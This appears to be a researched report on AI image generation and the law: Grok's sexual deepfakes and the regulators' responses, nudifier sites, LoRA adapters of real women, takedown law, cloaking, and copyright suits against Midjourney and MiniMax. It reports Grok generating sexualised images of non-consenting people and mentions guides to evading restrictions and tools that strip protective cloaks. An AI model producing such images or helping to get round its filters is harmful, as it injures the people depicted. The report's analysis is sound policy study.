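Reuters tested the restrictions with photographs of its own reporters, fully clothed, and in many cases told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused when Reuters gave them such prompts, so companies already had the technology to block these requests.

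In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The images may be older than the restrictions, so Wired's finding is better evidence of poor removal than of a failing filter. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents.

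Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### What the regulators have done

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service. Eleven months later, it has announced no decision on Grok. In a 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then, X had fixed a fault, largely unrelated to Grok, that let unverified accounts see some pornography.

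The British law is a poor fit for an image generator. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that it regulates what users share with one another and treats an AI picture in a post like any other post. Ofcom therefore decided in February that xAI, which makes the model, was outside its jurisdiction. The case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom then announced an audit in which its researchers would use test accounts on X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Britain's privacy regulator opened its own inquiry.

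The European Commission opened a case against X in January under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. That case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that X didn't mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although Grok was built into the site, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have covered it in the reports, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

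California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Private plaintiffs have also sued the company, claiming it left out industry-standard safeguards.

X introduced its own restrictions within 16 days of the feature's launch, under public and political pressure. The British and European cases have yet to produce a ruling.

### Refusing the edit, whoever is in the picture

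The best protection for the schoolteacher is a rule that the service won't undress or sexualise any real person in an uploaded photograph. The service doesn't have to know who she is, so it needs no gallery of known faces, and its false alarms don't increase as it protects more people. It does have to judge whether the upload shows a real person and whether the new picture is more revealing or sexual than the original. An output classifier can make that comparison.

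An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended for such images, or if its design makes them reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" technical measures to prevent them. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose.

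The ban therefore covers general image generators and chatbots as well as "nudifiers", services built to undress people in photographs. Altering an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act, so a photographer can still correct the lighting in a nude portrait. A classifier would need to make a similar distinction.

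Refusing all such edits of real people is stricter than the law, which allows them with consent. It would wrongly block a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, a retailer with a signed release from a model, and perhaps a surgeon illustrating the result of a breast reconstruction. Nobody has published how often this happens. The service can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented, and a user's declaration proves little. A live recording like the one Sora required for cameos would work better, but it would mean collecting a face scan from someone who wants an intimate picture. The wrongful blocks seem acceptable, since the people affected can usually get their picture some other way, and a victim has no comparable remedy once a fake has spread.

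The rule doesn't prevent other abuse, such as a fake picture of a classmate in a prison uniform or a colleague drunk at work. Blocking every real face, as ByteDance did in CapCut, would prevent those pictures, but it would also block most of what people use a photo editor for.

On the day the ban began, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard was a box or pop-up where users confirmed that they had consent. In a test of ten sites with a realistic picture of an invented person, none rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. An invented person's consent isn't needed, so the test doesn't strictly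 prove that the sites would do the same to a real person, but a site would need an unusually good detector to tell the two apart. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators test with real photographs donated for the purpose.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office alone supervises systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. Small sites will be harder to reach, since many have no obvious office or owner in Europe. The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead users to them. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

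### Twenty photographs and a small file

At least two of the nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's safeguards and train an adapter to reproduce a new face.

Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay fixed, and training learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

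$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If $B$ has 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, their product has the same shape as $W$, but $B$ and $A$ together contain only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so the finished adapter is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the same base model can add it.

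In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that some adapter makers reported using as few as 20 photographs and an ordinary consumer computer. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needed a few hundred photographs to learn a face in its original training. An adapter needs fewer because the base model can already generate faces and has to learn only what is particular to this one. The 20 photographs also make up most or all of the adapter's training data, whereas in the original training a person's photographs are scattered among billions of others. An adapter can therefore restore a face that the developer filtered out of the original training data or erased from the model.

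### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted publicly downloadable adapters and other model variants. For ethical reasons, they generated no images and worked from the names, tags and descriptions that uploaders had written. On Civitai they collected every model tagged "Celebrity", which they found almost always meant realistic pictures of an identifiable person. These 34,439 models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters.

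The tag was misleading in that more than 1,000 of the models carried a tag for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a model, half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. They included only models in regular use from the Stable Diffusion and newer Flux families. They counted a model if its name or description pointed to a real person, even through a role such as "Walter White", Bryan Cranston's character in *Breaking Bad*.

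| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models labelled | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Models of identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those depicting women | 95% | 97% |

Across both families, 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Downloads on Civitai were even more skewed, with about 1.46 million for models of women and about 24,000 for models of men.

These figures count models, and several models may depict the same person. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands. The count also leaves out untagged models and anything people shared privately, where one would expect to find a model of a classmate or former partner. The figures are therefore good evidence of a large public trade in women's likenesses, but not of how many private people have been targeted.

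It also does not show how many of the models people used for sexual pictures. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. But its rules at the time applied to the sample pictures on a model's page and did not clearly forbid the model itself. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 such models there. They found no realistic models of children on either site, which suggests that a host can keep a category out if it tries.

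### Civitai's ban and the payment companies

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. It cited new laws, including the American Take It Down Act, and payment companies. Its card processor had just stopped serving it because of the site's AI-made sexual content, and Civitai told users that it needed the change to continue talks with a replacement. Hosts had known about such models for years, but Civitai, the largest of them, banned them completely only when it was threatened with losing card payments.

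Payment companies make effective but crude regulators. They can act within days, and a site that sells subscriptions can't ignore them. But they base decisions on their own view of commercial risk, and nobody can appeal those decisions as they could a court's. Their pressure on Civitai began with legal adult content, and the eventual ban covered respectful portraits of consenting adults as well as sexual fakes.

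Many of the models survived the ban. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a number equal to about one in seven of the models in the Oxford count. Hugging Face doesn't depend on selling adult content, so the pressure that worked on Civitai is weaker there. Nobody knows how many other models went to private groups or stayed on the computers of people who had already downloaded them. The ban still made the models harder to find for people who would only have searched a popular website, and stopped new ones from appearing on Civitai.

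Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that under the new EU rules, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as if they had developed a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against blaming the original developers for every misuse, since that could cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The compromise is fair to developers, but the person liable may be an anonymous user who trained an adapter at home.

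### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, applies after someone publishes an intimate image. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host user content to give people a way to report such images, and to remove a reported image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

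Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's notice and removal requirements enter into effect* reports that the FTC has opened a complaint website and sent companies warning letters. Violations should be easy to prove. According to Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, the FTC can check whether a site has posted the required notice, and one complaint showing a valid request and a picture still online is enough.

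The Take It Down Act's removal deadline helps victims. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the Digital Services Act nor data-protection law sets a fixed deadline in the EU. But the Take It Down Act leaves three gaps in the cases described here. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside it. It covers publishing an image, but not making one or hosting an adapter that can make thousands. And it requires platforms to remove identical copies of a reported image, but victims have to find and report each new picture of them made with the same adapter.

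Finding deepfakes is itself a burden. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which placed a link to a nudifier beside the politician's biography or official portrait. A duty to remove deepfakes does little about these pages, because the fake doesn't exist until a visitor makes it.

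The Act also creates a risk of wrongful blocks. It protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted it no formal way to contest the removal. A cautious platform will therefore tend to delete whatever someone reports, which may include news photographs or a consenting adult's own work.

### Altering photographs before posting them

Cloaking would let people protect themselves. A program makes tiny changes to a photograph, nearly invisible to a viewer, that cause a model to learn the face badly. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) designed such changes against the kind of training that teaches a model one person. For a photograph $x$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

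$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^{*}(x+\delta),\, x\big)$$

Here $\theta^{*}(x+\delta)$ is the model after training on the altered photograph, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on the original. The limit $\eta$ keeps the change to each pixel small. In the paper's experiments, models trained on cloaked photographs produced distorted faces or failed to reproduce the person. The protection weakened as the researchers mixed in unaltered photographs.

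*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) applied the same idea to reference images, so that an AI editor would produce an unrealistic result. The paper argued that the companies behind the models should help make the protection last, rather than leaving it to individuals.

The main weakness of cloaks is that their protection may not last. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues identified the basic problem in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), a study of earlier cloaks against face matchers. A person has to choose the alteration when they post a photograph and can't change the copies that others have saved, so someone who wants to misuse the photograph can wait for a newer model or a tool that removes the cloak. In 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested several cloaks that artists used to protect their style, including one based on *Anti-DreamBooth*,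 and found that ordinary image-processing tools could defeat them all. *LightShed* (2025) introduced a program that learns to recognise and remove such alterations. It identified pictures protected by Nightshade, a popular tool, with 99.98% accuracy.

The last two studies concerned artwork, and a cloak for faces might fare somewhat better or worse. The argument about time applies equally to faces and artwork. The schoolteacher would also have to cloak every picture of herself before it went online, including those that her friends, her school and the local newspaper took. An adapter needs about 20 uncloaked pictures of her, and an image editor needs one.

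## The studios' copyright suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company in San Francisco, on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September, and the court joined the two cases. The three studios then sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose Hailuo AI service makes pictures and short videos. Neither case has reached trial, and no court has yet found that either company infringed the studios' copyright.

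### What the studios claim

The studios allege that both companies copied their films and artwork without permission to train their models, and they also object to what the models produce. A subscriber who asks Midjourney for Darth Vader gets a detailed, downloadable image of the character. Disney and Universal call the service a "virtual vending machine" for such copies in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), these suits put more weight on outputs than earlier suits against AI developers, which mostly concerned training.

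The studios mainly argue that Midjourney and MiniMax make the pictures themselves and are therefore direct infringers. In case a judge decides that the subscribers make them, the studios also plead secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. A company can be liable for contributory infringement if it intentionally brings about the infringement, or for vicarious infringement if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it. In the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the argument for control is that Midjourney can leave works out of its training data and can control what its subscribers ask for.

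Midjourney and MiniMax already block some violent and nude pictures, and the studios argue that they could block characters too. Disney and Universal had asked Midjourney either to reject prompts for their characters or to screen the finished pictures, both measures that other services use.

Midjourney apparently tried something similar. In the parties' *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document for the court, the studios say that after Midjourney launched its video feature, it refused to animate some pictures of their characters, then removed the restriction about two months later. Midjourney's part of the document doesn't mention this. If the studios are right, Midjourney could build such a filter and chose not to keep it. Their account doesn't show how well the filter worked, or how many of the users' own cartoon characters it blocked.

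Choosing not to filter could make infringement wilful. A US court can award damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100 works, wilfulness would raise the maximum from $3 million to $15 million. Disney and Universal say Midjourney made $300 million in 2024, so a court order to add filters might affect the company more than damages of that size.

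The studios want such an order. Their lawyer, David Singer, has said they want to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to shut it down, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney*.

### When copyright protects a character

The leading case on copyright in characters in California's federal courts is *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which an appeals court ruled that Mark Towle had infringed copyright by selling replicas of the Batmobile. The court treated the car as a character and set three conditions for protecting a character. It must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. It must have consistent traits that make it recognisable whenever it appears, even if its looks change. It must also be especially distinctive and contain some unique expression, which rules out a stock figure such as a magician in standard magician's clothes.

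Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery wrote their case against MiniMax with these conditions in mind. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes Superman's blue bodysuit, red cape and S-shaped emblem, as well as his superhuman speed and his other life as Clark Kent of Metropolis.

To win, a studio must show that it owns a protected character, that the defendant copied it, and that the result is substantially similar to the character's protected parts. Courts in California first compare the two works objectively, often with help from experts, and set aside ideas and stock features that anyone may use. A jury then decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the two similar in their overall concept and feel.

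If a user asks for Superman lifting a bus and gets a man with the suit, cape and emblem, the picture is almost certainly substantially similar to the copyrighted character. The similarity comes from what the picture shows, not from the name in the prompt. If the model had responded to the same prompt with a bald man in a grey tracksuit, that picture would not have infringed.

If a user describes a flying hero from a dying planet, in blue and red with a letter on his chest, the model can draw Superman as closely as if the user had named him. Courts accepted long before AI that a work can infringe the copyright in a character without naming him. In 1995 a judge in Los Angeles stopped Honda from running a commercial with a suave, unnamed hero fleeing a villain in a helicopter, because it probably infringed the copyright in James Bond. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*,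 the studios similarly allege that Midjourney can draw a protected character from a bare-bones prompt that doesn't identify one.

A third user asks only for a superhero in a cape, a character type that nobody owns. In 1983 an appeals court in New York held that *The Greatest American Hero*, a television series about a bumbling teacher with a flying suit, was not substantially similar to Superman. But even this prompt can produce an infringing picture if the model adds an S-shaped emblem the user didn't request.

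Prompt filters easily catch the first request but often miss the second, as the CopyCat experiments showed. An output classifier comes closer to the legal test because it examines the picture.

Midjourney also disputes what the studios own. It says many of their copyright registrations expressly exclude material related to the characters, and that some older works may have lost protection because their owners didn't follow the rules on notice and renewal. These arguments could remove some characters from the case but are unlikely to remove all of them.

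### The MiniMax ruling

On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case against MiniMax. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a plausible claim. The studios can therefore try to prove their case.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, the defendants argued that an American court lacked jurisdiction over them, that the studios hadn't shown they owned the characters separately from the films, and that the infringement theory was inadequate. The judge rejected the jurisdiction argument mainly because the defendants had applied for an American trademark on the name MiniMax. On the ownership argument, he cited *Towle* and found that the complaint identified dozens of well-known characters distinctive enough for protection.

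In the dispute over outputs, MiniMax's Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, pointed out that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos their own lawyers had made with Hailuo. It argued that copyright owners cannot infringe their own copyright, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026). The judge nevertheless found that the samples plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He reproduced one in his order, a picture of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) reports.

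The lawyers' samples are good evidence of what Hailuo can do, but poor evidence of how often customers do it. The studios may later need evidence of customers' use, especially to prove secondary liability, which requires infringement by someone else. The lawyer Aaron Moss has noted that the complaint also cites subscribers' own videos of Spider-Man, Batman and the Simpsons on Instagram.

MiniMax's advertising supported the claim of contributory infringement. The company called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and promoted it with pictures of the Joker, Groot and a Minion. It also sponsored tutorials that showed users how to make videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The judge found that these allegations, if true, amounted to active steps to induce infringement.

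The training claim also survived. Nanonoble had argued that American copyright law did not apply because the training took place outside the United States. The studios may still have to rebut that with evidence of where MiniMax made its copies.

### Midjourney's two main defences

Midjourney says that training on publicly available pictures is fair use. It argues that its models learn how words relate to objects, that this transforms the originals into something new, and that no real market exists for the data needed to train them. In deciding whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

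Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* points out that a recognisable Darth Vader could infringe copyright even if training is fair use. Midjourney therefore defends the outputs separately, saying that users have made more than a billion pictures, that the vast majority have nothing to do with the studios, and that many pictures of characters are criticism, commentary or non-commercial fan art. Some of that is probably true, but a small share of a billion pictures can still be a large number, and a satirical cartoon of Darth Vader raises different fair-use questions from an imitation film poster.

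Midjourney's other defence is that its users make the pictures. In American law, a direct infringer must itself cause the copying, so a photocopier's owner is usually protected from claims over what customers copy. Farella Braun + Martel's *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* compares Midjourney's position with Sony's in 1984, when the Supreme Court protected its video recorders because people widely used them for legitimate purposes.

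The comparison with a photocopier or video recorder is limited because someone using either machine has to supply the original. A Midjourney user types "Darth Vader", and the model supplies the mask, armour and lighting. This makes the company look more like the maker of the picture, though the user still chose the subject. The user contributes even less when a generic prompt unexpectedly produces a protected character.

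Midjourney also complains that the studios never sent notices identifying particular pictures, which it says it would have removed under its takedown procedure. Notices might have cleared some pictures from its public gallery, but they wouldn't have stopped users from generating new pictures of characters such as Darth Vader.

### Cox v. Sony and the July motion

The Supreme Court strengthened Midjourney's position in March 2026 when it ruled for Cox, an internet provider. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), knowing about infringement and failing to act more firmly is no longer enough for contributory liability. The copyright owner must show that the company induced infringement or offered a service with no substantial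 lawful use.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. According to Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, she objected that the new rule undermined the incentives in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online services that meet conditions such as acting on infringement notices. The same objection applies to filters, because a company has less reason to prevent infringement if ignoring known infringement carries no contributory liability.

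Lower courts are already applying the decision:

- Judge Sidney Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).
- A copyright owner who wanted eBay to keep certain karaoke machines from being listed again lost his claim, as Eric Goldman's blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* describes.
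- A claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived because its software toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the case turned on those scripts rather than on the toolkit as a whole.

On 21 July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim, arguing that they hadn't alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney replied in August that the studios were relying partly on other people's conduct, which they couldn't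 attribute to the company.

Much may depend on how Midjourney promoted its service. The studios allege that it used their characters in its marketing. The Center for Art Law describes an "Explore" page where Midjourney displays a selection of users' pictures, which advertises what the service can do. The page seems to be weaker evidence of encouragement than MiniMax's sponsored tutorials, because a gallery can show characters without inviting anyone to copy them. The evidence would be stronger if Midjourney employees chose the pictures to attract subscribers.

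Midjourney's motion concerns only contributory infringement. If the motion succeeds, the studios can still argue that Midjourney makes the pictures itself, or that it is vicariously liable because it controls the service and profits from it. The motion was pending in mid-October, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Midjourney*, which follows the case, lists no ruling since.

### The studios' own AI and Midjourney's training data

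Midjourney also wants to know whether the studios train AI on other people's work. In a 29 June filing, it argued that such training by the studios would be "powerful evidence" that the industry considers the practice fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It also accused the studios of having "unclean hands", meaning that their own misconduct should count against them. Singer has called the request for this information a "fishing expedition".

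Two weeks earlier, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin had refused most of what Midjourney wanted but ordered the studios to produce some information relevant to market harm, technical safeguards and the scope of any court order. At a hearing on 17 August, Judge Kronstadt questioned those limits and suggested that the studios' use of copyrighted works might be relevant to fair use, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

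Midjourney also asked for every prompt the studios tried, including those that didn't produce an infringing picture. Richlin mostly refused this too. The missing prompts would help to show how often the generator reproduces characters, which readers can't work out from a complaint that shows only the successes. For example, 50 infringing pictures in 60 attempts would mean the model produces them almost on demand, while 50 in 5,000 would mean it rarely does.

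On 29 September, Richlin approved an agreement that will give the studios much better information about the training. Midjourney must give their lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the copy must include captions and any stored embeddings, and that a named person must swear that nothing is missing.

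Experts could then count how many pictures of Darth Vader were in each version's training data and how often the captions named him. That would extend Verma and colleagues' estimates to characters and to a commercial model, but the public may see only what the parties later include in court filings.

The two cases stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Question | MiniMax | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
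| Can the US court hear the case? | Yes, at this stage | Midjourney does not dispute it |
| Does copyright protect the characters? | The studios' claim is plausible | Undecided |
| Did training infringe copyright? | The studios' claim is plausible | Undecided |
| Do the outputs infringe copyright? | The studios' claim is plausible | Undecided |
| Did the company induce users to infringe? | The studios' claim is plausible because of the advertising | Midjourney's motion is pending |
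| Is any of it fair use? | Undecided | Undecided |

### What Chinese courts required in the Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have gone further and ruled on what a provider should have done. The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had sued a company whose website generated pictures of him on request. The company had bought access to a model that another developer trained.

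The court found that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman and had neglected its duties as a provider, because it gave users no way to report infringement, didn't warn them about copyright and didn't clearly label the generated pictures. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, but refused to order changes to training data that the company didn't control.

During the case the company started blocking the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the character with related words such as "Tiga", the name of one version of him. The court therefore ordered the company to continue with measures such as keyword filtering until ordinary prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. Under this standard, having a filter isn't enough if ordinary prompts still produce such pictures, but the company needn't stop every user who makes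 an elaborate effort to get around the filter.

In a second case, users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained adapters on them and shared the results. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, and a higher court upheld the decision in December 2024. The courts found that the platform should have noticed and acted, because Ultraman was famous and the platform displayed the material prominently and made money from the service. They did not expect it to inspect everything in advance. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan.

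Under *Cox*, an American court might well reject a similar claim, because a platform's failure to act wouldn't show that it had encouraged infringement. Both Chinese awards are too small to worry a large company much. The Guangzhou court's order to filter matters more, and the court issued it even though it was still unsettled whether training on copyrighted pictures is legal.

### Munich, London and the European code

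European courts have disagreed about whether a model itself can be an infringing copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, that the exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies, and that OpenAI rather than its users was responsible for the outputs.

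If that reasoning survives on appeal, an output filter alone won't protect developers, and they will have a reason to remove repeated works from their training data or obtain licences. The ruling is harder to apply to characters, because a model can learn a character like Snoopy without storing any one drawing of him.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It held that a model that doesn't store copies of its training pictures isn't an "infringing copy" under British law. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It had also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, which gave Getty what it wanted on that point, so the court didn't rule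 on it. The judge found some trademark infringement because older versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermark.

Courts haven't settled these questions, but companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms. The code is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate, so a signatory could probably comply with a filter that still lets many characters through. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

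### Does adding a filter lower or raise legal risk?

A filter can count against a company. Vicarious liability depends partly on the right and ability to control infringement, and blocking Darth Vader shows that the company has that ability. A filter might also weaken the argument that users make the pictures, since the company helps decide which characters can appear. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* describes a case in which Disney was the defendant. In September 2025 an appeals court restored a jury's verdict that Disney was vicariously liable for a contractor's use of visual-effects software in *Beauty and the Beast*.

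However, a company that already blocks nudity has shown that it can control its service, so adding a character filter reveals little new about that control. The filter also reduces the number of infringing pictures, which lowers the company's exposure to every kind of claim about outputs, and it gives the company evidence that it didn't intend infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters as a sign of bad intent when other evidence pointed the same way, though it said the failure alone would not be enough.

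Filtering a model's output can also help a developer defend its training in court. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic used software to keep infringing text from reaching users, and that the case would have been different if users had received infringing copies. Other judges don't have to follow his ruling, but Midjourney can't easily make the same argument while its service generates images of Darth Vader on request.

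Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides settled part of the dispute by agreeing that Anthropic would maintain its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models. The agreement didn't restrict Anthropic's use of lyrics for training. Midjourney and the studios could settle on similar terms, with a list of characters in place of songs.

On balance, a filter probably lowers the legal risk for a company that runs its own generator. Building a filter and then switching it off without a good reason, as the studios say Midjourney did, is the riskiest course because it suggests that the company could control the infringement and acted wilfully. *Cox* has weakened the case for filtering mainly for companies that host or sell tools that other people use to infringe. These companies can reduce their risk of contributory liability simply by keeping famous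 characters out of their advertisements.

The law gives companies little reason to make these filters accurate. A studio can sue over Darth Vader, but a user whose own masked villain is rejected by the filter usually has no claim. Small copyright owners also have less influence than the studios. An American cartoonist normally has to register a work before suing. If the infringement began before registration, the cartoonist can't get the statutory damages available to the studios, unless the work was registered within a short grace period after publication. A company that wants to avoid expensive lawsuits will therefore start with characters like Darth Vader and block anything that looks much like them.

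## The musicians' right-of-publicity suit against Suno

Copyright can protect a recording of a song but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a musician whose voice a generator imitates has to rely on personality rights. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, a Massachusetts company whose service turns a short prompt into a finished song with a written description and cover art. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes no copyright claim. It relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law about biometric data. The four musicians want to represent all the musicians in those places whose names Suno accepts as prompts.

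Many musicians have sold the rights to their recordings, so a copyright claim would belong to their record labels. The labels had already sued Suno and its competitor Udio for copyright infringement in 2024. According to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, the labels pointed to recognisable vocals in the generated songs but made no right-of-publicity claim.

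### What a singer has to prove

Congress has not passed the proposed federal right over digital replicas, so the musicians depend on state laws with different requirements. These are the main ones in three of the states:

| | What the law protects | What use it forbids | What else the musician must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anything that identifies the person to an ordinary viewer or listener | Selling or advertising a product, or fundraising | No written consent |
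| California (common law) | Anything by which the public recognises the person | Any use to the defendant's advantage | No consent, and resulting harm |
| New York | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice | Advertising or trade within the state | No written consent |

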